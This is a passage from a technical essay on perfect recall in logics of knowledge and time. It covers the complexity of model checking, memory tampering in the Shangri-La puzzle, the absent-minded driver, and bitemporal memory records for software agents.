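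DLEK does not completely separate the two stores. It represents an explicit belief as a set of worlds that the agent's background knowledge allows. Everything the agent knows is true in all the worlds its knowledge allows, so every piece of background knowledge corresponds to the same set. An agent that explicitly believes one thing it knows therefore explicitly believes everything it knows. The robot, for example, cannot retrieve what a red light means without also retrieving everything else in its long-term memory. A realistic model of retrieval would have to distinguish between beliefs that are true in the same worlds.

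### Strategies that forget in nested formulas

Logics of strategic ability describe what agents can achieve by choosing their actions. In alternating-time temporal logic, ATL*, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ means that agent a has a strategy that guarantees φ. In the version with "perfect recall", a strategy chooses an action based on the whole history of states, and it must choose the same action after histories that the agent cannot distinguish. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici show in *ATL∗ With Truly Perfect Recall* that these agents can still forget.

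In one example, a shuffler puts a ball under the left or the right of two open shells while a guesser watches. The shuffler then closes the shells, and the guesser picks one. At the start, the guesser has a winning strategy, which is to remember where the ball went and pick that shell.

In the standard semantics, the formula "the shuffler can bring about a situation in which the guesser has no winning strategy" is also true at the start. The semantics evaluates the inner claim about the guesser as if a new history began just after the shells close. The two positions of the ball look the same at that moment, so no single choice wins in both. This evaluation leaves out the guesser's earlier observation, even though nothing in the game made the guesser forget it.

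The same happens to knowledge, which ATL* can define as the ability to guarantee that something is true now. While the left shell is open with the ball in it, the guesser knows that the ball will be under the left shell at the next moment. When that moment comes, the guesser no longer knows that the ball is there under the standard semantics. KT2 therefore fails, even though the agents know the time and their strategies can depend on complete histories.

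Bulling and colleagues repair the semantics by evaluating every formula on a complete path and the current position on it. For a nested strategy operator, they consider all histories from the beginning of the game that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The guesser can then still use the earlier observation, and the formula about the shuffler becomes false. They prove that the two semantics agree for agents that always see the full state of the game, since these agents can learn nothing from the past that they cannot see in the present.

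## How much memory and computation perfect recall demands

An agent with perfect recall generally needs an unlimited number of local states because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, it may have infinitely many different histories in a single system.

### Storage

Suppose the lamp can be lit or dark at each step, in any pattern. After 20 readings there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, and the logging agent needs a different local state for each. But 20 bits are enough to record the history, one for each reading. If the log must also show how many readings there have been, there are 2,097,150 possible logs of one to 20 readings, and 21 bits are enough to identify any one of them.

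The number of local states therefore grows exponentially with the number of readings, while the storage needed grows linearly. An agent that takes one binary reading per second for a year needs about four megabytes of storage, although the number of possible histories has about 9.5 million digits.

When every pattern is possible, 20 readings take 20 bits to store, whatever the encoding. With only 19 bits there would be fewer local states than histories, so two different histories would end in the same state. An agent that can exclude most patterns in advance needs much less memory. If a lamp flashes at most once in 20 readings, for example, there are only 21 histories, and five bits are enough to distinguish them.

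A synchronous agent needs infinitely many local states, because it needs at least one new state for each time. An agent without a clock can have perfect recall with finitely many states, but only if it eventually stops noticing anything. With N local states, it can change state at most N − 1 times in a run, because it never returns to a state it has left. The observer that records only changes in the lamp needs three states if there is at most one flash: "dark", "dark, lit" and "dark, lit, dark".

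A finite memory can also be enough to answer a particular question. For example, one bit can record whether the lamp has ever been lit. An agent that stores only this bit and the current reading lacks perfect recall, but it knows as much about this question as an agent with a complete log. Model-checking algorithms use the same idea.

### Deciding which formulas are valid

The table shows how much memory and computation it takes to decide whether a formula built from K, X and U is valid, as a function of the formula's length. Halpern and colleagues compiled these results, mostly from earlier work by Halpern and Vardi.

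| Language | All systems | Systems with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | polynomial space | double-exponential time |
| Two or more agents | polynomial space | non-elementary time |
| Two or more agents and common knowledge | exponential time | no algorithm and no complete axiom system |

Double-exponential time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n. Non-elementary time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Here the tower's height is one more than the formula's alternation depth, which is the number of nested K operators, counting consecutive operators for the same agent as one. K₁¬K₂K₁p has alternation depth 3, but K₁GK₁p has depth 1, because temporal operators don't count. With a single agent the depth is at most 1, which gives the two exponentials in the first row.

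For agents with perfect recall, these requirements are the same whether or not the system is synchronous or has a unique initial state. They fall sharply if the system is synchronous, has a unique initial state, and its agents also do not learn. Exponential space is then enough, even with common knowledge, because all agents always know the same things.

### Tracking the possible states of one system

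Model checking concerns one given system instead of a whole class of systems. The system is usually a finite graph whose nodes are system states and whose arrows show which state can follow which. A run is a path through the graph, and the agent observes some feature of each system state in the run. With perfect recall, the agent's local state is the list of these observations. Even a small graph allows infinitely many lists, so an algorithm cannot go through them one by one.

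It can instead track the system states that the agent currently considers possible. After each step, it finds every state that can follow one of these and keeps those that fit the new observation.

For example, a pump can be intact, cracked but not leaking, or cracked and leaking. An intact pump can stay intact or crack. A cracked pump can stay as it is or start leaking, and a leaking pump can keep leaking or stop, though it stays cracked. The operator knows that the pump is intact at time 0 and afterwards sees only whether the floor is wet, which it is exactly when the pump is leaking.

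| Time | Observation | States that could follow | Possible states now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | dry | | intact |
| 1 | dry | intact, cracked | intact, cracked |
| 2 | dry | intact, cracked, leaking | intact, cracked |
| 3 | wet | intact, cracked, leaking | leaking |
| 4 | dry | cracked, leaking | cracked |

At time 4 the operator knows that the pump is cracked. A clock agent with the same current observation would also consider an intact pump possible.

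However long the operator watches, the set of possible states is one of the four in the last column. A device that stored only this set would need four local states. It would not have perfect recall, because it returns to the same sets whenever a leak starts or stops and so does not record how many leaks there have been. But the set gives as much information about the pump's present condition and future behaviour as a complete log would, because what the pump can do next depends only on its present state. *Runtime Verification* calls a finite device of this kind a "knowledge monitor", and proves by induction on the number of observations that its set always contains exactly the states consistent with the observations.

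Computer scientists call this the subset construction because each set of system states becomes a single state of a new system. A graph with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states, so a graph with 20 states may require up to 1,048,575 sets. The pump's graph has three states and requires only four of its seven non-empty sets.

The method also works for agents without a clock. Such an agent updates the set of states it considers possible only when its observation changes. The new set includes every state the system could reach without another visible change. An operator who notices only changes therefore considers both an intact and a cracked pump possible from the start.

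Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden showed in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time* that, with one agent, polynomial space is enough to check any formula built from K, X and U. There are exponentially many sets, but in *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time*, Bozzelli, Maubert and Murano (2024) use an algorithm that never builds them all. It guesses a run one step at a time and stores only the current system state, the current set for each agent, some subformulas and a counter.

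The algorithm uses the counter to decide when to stop. If any run makes the formula true, then so does a run that eventually repeats itself, with an exponential limit on the lengths of the repeating part and the part before it. For the pump, with one agent and a formula with ten subformulas, the limit is 24,576 steps, which a 15-bit counter can reach.

Purely temporal formulas also require polynomial space, but Engelhardt and colleagues warn that adding knowledge can still make the problem harder. For a fixed temporal formula, the time needed grows only linearly with the size of the system. With K and perfect recall, some fixed formulas make the problem as hard as any that can be solved in polynomial space. This difference matters in practice because formulas tend to be short and systems large.

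### What one agent knows about another

In 1999, van der Meyden and Shilov showed that model checking for several agents with perfect recall is decidable but has non-elementary complexity. They also showed that it becomes undecidable when the language includes both common knowledge and "until". Their algorithm for the decidable case needs space polynomial in a tower of exponentials whose height is the number of nested K operators. If the tower starts from 5, it equals 2⁵ = 32 at height 1 and 2³² = 4,294,967,296 at height 2, and at height 3 it has more than a billion digits.

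To see where the tower comes from, suppose an inspector can see whether the pump is intact but cannot see the floor. At time 1 the operator considers both an intact and a cracked pump possible. In either case the inspector knows which it is, because a pump that is not intact must be cracked, since it cannot be leaking yet. The operator therefore knows that the inspector knows whether the pump is cracked, but does not know himself whether it is.

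To work this out, the algorithm needs the operator's set of possible states, {intact, cracked}, and, for each state in it, the inspector's set of possible states in that case. It therefore has to track a set of pairs, each made up of a system state and a set of states. A third K operator, for what the inspector knows about the operator's knowledge of the inspector, requires a set of pairs that each contain such a set of pairs. Since n things can form 2^n different sets, each change of agent adds an exponential.

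Nesting the same agent's knowledge adds nothing to the pairs, because the operator has the same set of possible states at every point he considers possible.

Bozzelli and colleagues turn this into a procedure that removes one layer of knowledge at a time:

1. Build a larger system in which each state consists of an old system state and every agent's set of possible states.
2. In this system, the truth of a formula such as "the inspector knows that the pump is cracked" depends only on the present state. Label each state with the innermost formulas of this kind that are true there.
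3. Treat these labels as simple propositions. The formula now has one alternation fewer, and the procedure can start again on the larger system.

With two agents, the construction turns the pump's three states into at most 3 × 2⁶ = 192 states. Repeating it gives up to 192 × 2³⁸⁴ states, a number with 118 digits.

The procedure stops when the alternation depth is 1, where polynomial space is enough. Depth 2 therefore needs exponential space, depth 3 double-exponential space, and so on. Bozzelli and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in general, which settles a question that had been open for 20 years. The same bounds hold with and without synchrony, and for linear and branching time. Two agents and one fixed formula for each depth are enough to reach these bounds, so the growth in space can come from the size of the system alone.

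They also compare perfect recall with weaker kinds of memory. For linear time, the costs are:

| What agents remember | Without common knowledge | With common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Only the current observation | polynomial space | polynomial space |
| The current observation and the time | polynomial space | polynomial space |
| Everything observed | one exponential of space for each alternation after the first | undecidable |
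| Everything observed, in synchronous systems without learning | polynomial space | polynomial space |

Agents with bounded memory fit into the first row once the modeller includes their memory contents in the system state. If finite machines describe the agents' memories, the system grows exponentially with the number of agents but only polynomially with the size of the machines. If agents remember the last n states, the system grows exponentially with n.

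Restricting communication can also reduce the resources needed. Engelhardt and colleagues show that if agents communicate only by broadcasting to everyone, polynomial space is enough for perfect recall, even with common knowledge. The towers of exponentials are therefore a worst case, which depends on agents having different private information and on formulas about what they know about each other.

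### When formulas refer to the past

For formulas that contain only past-time operators, nesting knowledge operators can require much less computation. In *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, Cohen and Lomuscio use a finite automaton to look for a history in which the formula is false. The automaton reads histories and accepts those that meet a given condition.

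Suppose an automaton accepts the histories in which φ is true. We can turn it into an automaton for Lφ, "the agent considers φ possible", by letting it read each state as any state that looks the same to the agent. The new automaton accepts a history if φ is true in some history that the agent cannot distinguish from it. We also have to combine the automaton with the system to exclude impossible histories, which multiplies its size by the number of system states but requires no subset construction. Negating a formula like Lφ does require one.

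A counterexample to K₁K₂K₁p is a history in which L₁L₂L₁¬p is true. No negation separates the three L operators, so the automaton stays small although the formula changes agents twice. Cohen and Lomuscio define a class of "positive" formulas for which the automaton always stays small. Checking a positive formula takes time polynomial in the size of the system for any fixed formula, and exponential in the length of the formula. For "negative" formulas, whose counterexamples contain K instead of L, the time is exponential in the size of the system, again regardless of how deeply the operators are nested. For other formulas, each alternation between L and negation adds one exponential to the time.

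In one example, a sender transmits a bit over a channel that delivers it either immediately or one step later. When the receiver gets the bit, the sender may not know that it arrived. One step later the receiver knows that the sender knows, and each further step adds another round of "the receiver knows that the sender knows". The claim that n steps are enough for n rounds is a positive formula with 2n nested K operators. For two rounds, the older method builds a tower of four exponentials, while the new bound is the 18th power of the number of system states. The claim that n rounds always take at least n steps is a negative formula.

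Combining past and future operators means that reasoning about even one agent's knowledge takes more memory and computation. Suppose a mechanic may replace a cracked pump without the operator noticing. When the floor is dry, the operator may then consider both "intact" and "cracked" possible, whether before the first leak or some time after it. The possible states are the same in both cases, but only in the second does the operator know that there has been a leak. An algorithm therefore has to store with each system state whether the pump has leaked on the way there. Bollig and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their observers track each system state together with a record of the temporal facts the formula refers to.

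There may be exponentially many such records, and an observer has to store a set of them. Bollig and colleagues prove that model checking at alternation depth 1 is complete for exponential space when formulas can refer to both past and future, compared with polynomial space when they can refer only to the future. Their upper bound also covers limits on the time between events, such as "within 1,000 steps".

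The proof of the lower bound encodes a tiling puzzle in which neighbouring tiles must have matching colours and each row contains 2ᵐ tiles. A run lists the tiles row by row, with their column numbers. Checking neighbours in the same row is easy, but a tile and the one above it are 2ᵐ tiles apart, so the system includes two marks, which may be on any tiles but which the agent cannot see. The past-time operators identify the tile above as the next one with the same column number. The agent knows "if the marks are on a tile and the one above it, their colours match" only if this is true for every placement of the marks, so a single K operator checks all vertical pairs at once.

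### Monitoring and explanation

Engelhardt and colleagues report that model-checking tools severely restrict how formulas can combine knowledge and time under perfect recall, because checking them is computationally demanding. They still consider perfect recall the most appropriate assumption for analysing security and for deriving protocols that make the best use of information. It suits security analysis because an attacker may keep everything it has seen.

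*Runtime Verification* (2026) and Bollig and colleagues (2026) adopt synchronous perfect recall for observers of a running system. In diagnosis, the observer must come to know that a fault has occurred. In opacity, it must never come to know that a secret event has occurred, written G¬K P *secret*. Neither requirement involves what one observer knows about another, so the alternation depth is 1 even when there are several observers. Most of the computation happens before the system starts. While the system runs, a finite monitor only updates its set of possible states.

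In one example, a display shows the same signal at every step, except that it goes blank for one step when a fault occurs. An observer with perfect recall knows about the fault immediately and never forgets it. The clock agent would lose this knowledge as soon as the signal returned. In another system, a faulty run looks normal until a warning appears, which may take any number of steps. The observer always learns of the fault eventually, but no fixed limit on the delay holds for all runs.

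Perfect recall also links detecting faults with ruling them out. For one observer, Bollig and colleagues show that these two requirements are equivalent for any delay D:

- Whenever a fault occurs, the observer knows within D steps that there has been one.
- As long as no fault has occurred, the observer knows that there had been none up to D steps ago.

Both fail exactly when some fault-free history looks the same as a history with a fault at least D steps before its end. If the fault occurred more than D steps before the end, we can cut both histories off D steps after the fault, and with perfect recall they still look the same.

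With several observers, the equivalence can fail. Suppose a device sends a report to one of two observers if it passes its startup test, and sends nothing if it fails. If it passes, that observer knows immediately that there was no fault. If it fails, each observer thinks the other may have received the report, so neither ever knows that there was a fault. Complete logs don't help, because the missing information is in the other observer's log.

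*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses the same kind of memory to define when a system is explainable to an agent. It adds an operator for statements about what might have happened under different circumstances. In its example, an applicant chooses a job and a gender to put on an application, and gets an offer if both match the recruiter's hidden preferences for that round. One requirement is that an applicant who gets no offer knows particular choices that could have led to one.

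If the applicant sees the preferences after each decision, the system meets this requirement. If the preferences stay hidden, a rejected applicant knows that a different application was needed, but not which one. Seeing the preferences afterward gives the applicant no more control over the outcome, because both sides choose at the same time.

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking for their logic is decidable on finite systems by translating its formulas into a first-order logic that can compare several runs at the same time step. According to Bollig and colleagues, the exact complexity of this model checking problem is still open. They also leave open how much complexity each additional change of agent adds when formulas in their own logic refer to the past.

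## Whether real agents can satisfy the principle

No human being has perfect recall for long. Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, gives the ordinary example of knowing that the Chicago White Sox won baseball's World Series in 2005 but no longer remembering how one learned it. Someone in this position has retained the fact without the earlier local states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory*, people tend to lose the evidence for their beliefs while keeping the beliefs.

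Machines need not lose information in this way, but their storage is finite, and an agent that keeps making new observations needs more and more of it. One reply is that real tasks end. If no run lasts longer than T steps, the agent needs only a log with room for T readings, which usually takes little storage. A cockpit recorder that keeps the last two hours has perfect recall of a one-hour flight. On a three-hour flight, it starts overwriting after two hours, and once the first minute is gone, it cannot distinguish two flights that differed only in that minute.

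The log must also be available to the agent, and a modeller has to decide whether a diary in a locked drawer counts. Philosophers face the same question about belief, since people recollect very few of their beliefs at any one time. Some hold that a disposition to recollect something is enough to justify believing it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that it is unclear when someone has one. If local states contain only what a person is recollecting now, perfect recall fails within minutes, because attention wanders and comes back. But if they contain whatever the right cue would bring to mind, a good player may have perfect recall of a card game.

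Software can have the same difficulty. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, describes a design for software agents built on large language models. When an agent's budget runs low, the design hides stored documents whose retrieval would use too much of it, so the agent cannot use information that is still in the system.

### The agent's reasoning or the modeller's view

An agent with a complete log may still not work out what follows from it. An ideal agent that learns that a key is in drawer 3 or 4, and then that it is in drawer 1 or 4, knows that it is in drawer 4. A real person could have both clues written down and never combine them. Better memory would not help, because the problem comes from the axioms for K, not those for recall.

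How serious this is depends on whether a model represents an agent's own reasoning or only the modeller's view of the agent from outside, a question Witzel raises at the end of his paper. The formal framework allows both readings, and what it means to lose no information depends on what information one ascribes to the agent.

On the modeller's reading, K *p* means that the information available to the agent rules out ¬*p*, whether or not the agent has noticed. An analyst can also attribute to the agent all the information in its history, including what it has forgotten. For example, the operator sees a wet floor and then a dry one, which together show that the pump is cracked. An accident investigator can conclude that the operator had received enough information to know this, even if the operator had forgotten the wet floor. But the investigator cannot infer that the operator would have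 shut the pump down. To predict behaviour, the model has to contain what the operator actually retained and worked out.

Security analysis gives a reason to assume perfect recall even for agents who may lack it. Suppose a screen shows the first half of a code at time 1 and the second half at time 2. An attacker who retains only the current reading never knows the whole code, but one who writes down the first half knows it at time 2. A proof of secrecy that assumes the attacker forgets would not apply to an attacker who takes notes.

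A proof that assumes perfect recall covers both attackers. If the forgetful attacker's local state depends only on what the other attacker has recorded, then any two points that look the same to the attacker with perfect recall also look the same to the forgetful one. The forgetful attacker therefore considers possible every point that the other does, so it knows no fact about the code that the other doesn't know.

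The assumption of perfect recall is cautious only when the aim is to keep an agent ignorant. If a legitimate user has to enter the code at time 2, a proof that a user with perfect recall will know it does not show that a user who forgets the first half will know it.

Assuming that an attacker draws every consequence is also cautious, but often too strong to be useful. Unlike remembering everything, which needs only storage, it would take computing power that nobody has. In public-key encryption, for example, anyone can have the encryption key, and that key and a ciphertext together determine the message. An attacker who drew every consequence would therefore know the message, and no such system would be secure. To avoid this, many security models treat a ciphertext as a symbol that can be decrypted only with the right key.

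### False memories and the road to Shangri-La

Human memory can also be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view is that remembering an event normally generates new content rather than simply reproducing a stored record. The encyclopedia cites arguments that this process does not generally make memory unreliable, and that the mechanisms behind some false memories help people have more true beliefs overall.

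An agent can satisfy perfect recall, as a condition on local states, even if its records are false. Suppose the logging agent's sensor is wired backwards, so the agent writes "dark" when the lamp is lit and "lit" when the lamp is dark. Every entry is false, but different series of flashes still produce different logs, so the agent has perfect recall. If it believes the log, its beliefs about the lamp are false. Perfect recall fails when two different pasts lead to the same record, even if the record is true in one of them.

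In a thought experiment that Frank Arntzenius published in 2003, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide a traveller's route. If the coin lands heads, the traveller goes by the mountains and keeps all memories of the trip. If it lands tails, the traveller goes by the sea, and on arrival the guardians replace the memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. The traveller knows all this from the start.

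| Time | Local state after heads | Local state after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0, before the toss | waiting | waiting |
| 1, on the way | on the mountain path | on the sea path |
| 2, in Shangri-La | remembers the mountains | seems to remember the mountains |

The two entries in the last row describe the same local state, because the traveller cannot tell a real memory from an implanted one. The traveller can therefore distinguish the two runs at time 1 but not at time 2, which violates the one-step condition for perfect recall.

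Perfect recall fails in both runs. After heads, nobody alters the traveller's memory, which is vivid and correct. At time 1 the traveller knew that the path led through the mountains, so Y K *mountains* is true at time 2. But K Y *mountains* is false, because the traveller has to consider it possible that the coin landed tails. The possibility that the guardians replaced the memory is enough to break perfect recall, because it adds a second way to reach the same local state. Without the tails run in the system, the same traveller with the same memory would have perfect recall.

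Arntzenius used the case against conditionalization, the rule that after learning E, one's new probability for H should equal one's old probability for H given E. At time 1, a traveller on the mountain path is certain of heads. Conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1, so under this rule the traveller should stay certain. But many philosophers agree with Arntzenius that in Shangri-La the traveller's probability for heads should be ½. One can get this answer by starting again from the probabilities before the toss. Heads and tails were equally likely, and both lead to the same apparent memory, so that memory is not evidence for either.

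### A remote possibility of tampering

Weatherson accepts that this traveller, whom he calls Hugh, does not know which way he came. Hugh has a good reason to distrust his memory, since he would have had a false one if a coin had landed the other way. But Weatherson holds that a fact someone has learned can remain part of their evidence until they forget it or get a good reason to distrust their memory. He therefore denies that people must always infer the past from how things now seem to them.

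Weatherson's main argument uses a variant with two travellers, Sati and Joe. Before setting out, everyone has to choose a spread for their toast. Sati chooses Vegemite and goes by the mountains. The priests of Shangri-La dislike people who choose Marmite and toss a coin for them. If it lands tails, the priests send them by the sea and then replace their memories, so that they seem to remember choosing Vegemite and crossing the mountains. Joe chooses Marmite and his coin lands tails. When Sati hears about the practice, she is glad she chose Vegemite. Weatherson argues that she still knows which route she took, while Joe should not be very confident about his own.

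The S5 logic of knowledge cannot represent both judgements. If Sati and Joe have the same local state, neither knows which way they came. If their local states differ, and only people who came by the sea can be in Joe's state, then Joe knows that he came by the sea, which is absurd.

A model of Weatherson's view must have one-way accessibility, so that Joe considers Sati's situation possible but Sati does not consider Joe's possible. Perfect recall then fails for Joe but not for Sati. Negative introspection also fails for Joe. He does not know how he came, but he considers possible a situation in which he would know, so he does not know that he does not know.

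KD45 allows a similar distinction for beliefs. Suppose Hugh always trusts his memory, so in Shangri-La he considers only the heads run possible. After heads, he correctly remembers his earlier beliefs. After tails, he has forgotten believing that he was on the sea path and seems to remember believing that he was in the mountains, so the axiom P B *p* → B P B *p* fails only after tails. Whether the possibility of tampering harms an untampered memory depends on what the model is for. A model of what Hugh's present state guarantees must include the tails run, while a model of what he will believe can let him ignore it.

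### Whether forgetting is irrational

Perfect recall compares an agent's states at different times. If it is a requirement of rationality, an agent whose beliefs are reasonable at every moment can still be irrational because of how those beliefs fit together over time. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that any such requirements exist. He argues that what someone ought to believe at a time depends on their past only through its effects on their present mental state.

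One objection is that people who keep changing their minds seem irrational. Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without any new evidence. Different physicists at a conference may hold the same range of views without being irrational. Hedden replies that the conference participants presumably have different evidence, while Frank has the same evidence all day. Frank's fault is that his beliefs do not match his evidence at the time. Unlike Frank, someone who has forgotten some evidence no longer has it, so Hedden's principles give no ground for criticizing them if their beliefs fit the evidence that remains.

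Hedden's main argument concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Conditionalization requires a duplicate's beliefs to fit the woman's earlier beliefs only if the two are the same person, so we would have to settle this dispute before saying what the duplicate should believe. Hedden finds this implausible, since what the duplicate should believe seems to depend only on its present evidence. The same argument would apply to perfect recall as a rational requirement, because perfect recall also relates an agent's state to that agent's earlier states.

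*Person moments make sense of anthropics* similarly treats the beliefs of one's past self as one source of information among others. If somebody may have tampered with one's memory, that is another fact to take into account.

Weatherson and Hedden may disagree less about the role of the past than they seem to. Hedden leaves open whether knowing something is itself a mental state. If it is, Sati and Joe are in different mental states, so even Hedden's principles could permit them to believe different things.

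A separate question is whether forgetting is a defect at all. According to Michaelian (2011), the default view is that forgetting is generally a cognitive vice that results from the poor design of human memory. He notes that this view may make an exception for information that someone no longer accepts after revising their beliefs. Perfect recall makes no such exception, so the agent who learned that the valve had been open all along must still remember having believed that it was closed.

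Forgetting the reasons for a belief can have worse effects than forgetting a rejected belief. In an example from Gilbert Harman, discussed by Weatherson, Karen draws a reasonable conclusion from misleading evidence and then forgets the evidence. Later she learns something that would have exposed it as misleading. Because she has forgotten why she reached her conclusion, she does not see that the new information matters, and she keeps her false belief. Harman considers this rational, since nobody has to keep track of the evidence for everything they believe. With perfect recall, Karen could have corrected her mistake, but it is hard to say at what point she reasoned badly.

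### The absent-minded driver

Someone who expects to forget can also plan for it. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. The usual payoffs are 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for missing both.

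A driver who remembers whether he has passed the first exit would continue there, leave at the second and get a payoff of 4. The absent-minded driver cannot follow this plan, because he has the same information at both exits and so has to use the same rule at both. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues.

He can do better by making a separate random choice at each exit. If he continues with probability *p*, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and misses both exits with probability *p*². His expected payoff is:

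4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. Tossing a coin before the trip would not help, because it could only decide between always leaving and always continuing. Those plans give payoffs of 0 and 1, so their average is never more than 1. A coin toss beforehand did help the earlier player who forgot their choice of left or right.

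The puzzle is whether the driver should stick to his plan once he is on the road. Suppose he planned to continue at every exit. When he reaches an exit, he may think it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2, more than the 1 he would get by continuing. But he would reason the same way at the first exit, so he would leave there and get 0.

The optimal random plan avoids this problem if he considers changing only his present choice. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on two-thirds of his trips, so three-fifths of the exits he meets are first exits. If he therefore assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first exit, leaving now is worth (2/5) × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 at the first exit, given what he will do at the second, and 1 at the second exit, for an average of (3/5) × 2 + (2/5) × 1 = 8/5. The two choices are worth the same,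 so he has no reason to abandon the plan. Forgetting reduces his expected payoff from 4 to 4/3, but it does not force him to choose irrationally.

The absent-minded driver, like Sleeping Beauty, has perfect recall under the definition based on local states in some models but not others. He has it if the model contains only the two exits, but not if it also includes the stretch of road between them. Game theorists count him as forgetful in either case because he does not remember his own choice.

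### Separating the rules from the player's memory

The driver's information set does not show why he confuses the exits. The motorway may have no signs, or he may have forgotten the ones he saw. Battigalli and Generoso can express this difference because they separate a game's messages from its players' memory. They represent a player's memory by a memory correspondence, which maps each sequence of messages and actions to the set of sequences the player cannot rule out afterwards.

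A player with perfect memory can rule out every sequence except the actual one. A player with statistical memory remembers how often each event occurred but not the order, so after 1, 0, 1 they also consider 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 1 possible. A player may even rule out the actual sequence, as Hugh does after tails if he trusts his memory. Ordinary information sets cannot represent this mistake because they always contain the actual position.

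In their version of the driver's story, the driver receives the message "You are at a crossing" at each exit. He has received it once at the first exit, but by the second he has received it, continued and received it again. The rules give him enough information to tell the exits apart, and he confuses them only because he remembers just the latest message.

Battigalli and Generoso prove that a game's information sets satisfy perfect recall if and only if they could arise under some set of rules when the players have perfect memory. They also prove that any information sets, including the driver's, could arise from some combination of rules and memory.

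The first result allows players in a game with perfect recall to have imperfect memories. Suppose Chloe decides whether Ann or Bob will move, the chosen player goes left or right, and then Dave moves, knowing the direction but not who chose it. The rules may have prevented Dave from learning the name, or he may have learned it and forgotten it. His information sets are the same in both cases, and they satisfy perfect recall.

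This separation also suggests how forgetful agents could satisfy the principle in practice. Battigalli and Generoso call feedback cumulative if later messages include the information from earlier ones, as the list of moves on an online chess platform does. Numbered exits would give the driver cumulative feedback too. So an agent with a poor memory can have perfect recall in a suitable environment, and whether real agents satisfy the principle partly depends on how people design the systems around them.

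### Records with two dates

Banu proposes such a design for software agents. For every fact, the agent's memory stores the date when it held in the world and the date when the system learned it. Database designers have long used this method. The memory is append-only, so a correction marks the old entry as superseded from a certain date and adds a new one, without deleting anything.

The second date lets the system distinguish a change in the world from the correction of a mistake. Suppose the system records at time 0 that a valve is closed, and at time 1 it learns either that an engineer has just opened it or that it was open all along. If the system's memory stored only the latest status, that status would change from "closed" to "open" in both cases.

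| Entries made by | State of the valve at | If the engineer has just opened it | If it was open all along |
|---|---|---|---|
| time 0 | time 0 | closed | closed |
| time 1 | time 0 | closed | open |
| time 1 | time 1 | open | open |

An auditor needs the first row. If the system started a pump at time 0 because the valve seemed closed, the auditor can use that row to see that the decision fitted the information recorded then, even if the information was false.

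If we treat the entries in force at a given time as the system's beliefs, the record guarantees P B *p* → B P B *p*, the axiom for remembering past beliefs. It also protects against invented memories, provided that nobody can backdate an entry. It does not guarantee P B *p* → B P *p*, which would require the system to still accept its past beliefs. A record that permits corrections should violate this second axiom, as in the last column, where the system once believed that the valve was closed at time 0 and no longer does.

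The complete record also has perfect recall in the sense of local states, since its present contents determine its contents at every earlier time, but the agent that uses it may not. Banu defines an agent's knowledge by what reaches its inputs now, so the agent cannot distinguish two histories that produce the same inputs, whatever the memory contains. If the agent asks only for the present state of the valve, it receives the answer "open" in both cases and does not learn that its earlier belief was false. To have perfect recall itself, the agent would need access to enough of the history to reconstruct its earlier inputs.

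Banu writes that an auditor can reconstruct exactly what the agent believed when it made a decision. This is true of the facts on record, but the agent may have failed to retrieve some of them, or may have relied on a conclusion it never stored. To support an audit of the agent's reasoning, the system would also have to record what the agent retrieved and inferred.

The two dates also cannot protect the record against someone who can rewrite it. An administrator who can replace entries without leaving a trace is in the same position as the guardians of Shangri-La. If some possible run includes such a replacement, the record's current contents may no longer be enough to determine its past, even in runs where the administrator does nothing. Weatherson's version of the story contains a possible remedy. Hugh secretly wears a camera, and his friend Laurie watches the pictures from far away, where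 the guardians cannot alter her memory, so she still knows which path he took. Similarly, an auditor could determine the record's past from a copy that the administrator cannot reach.
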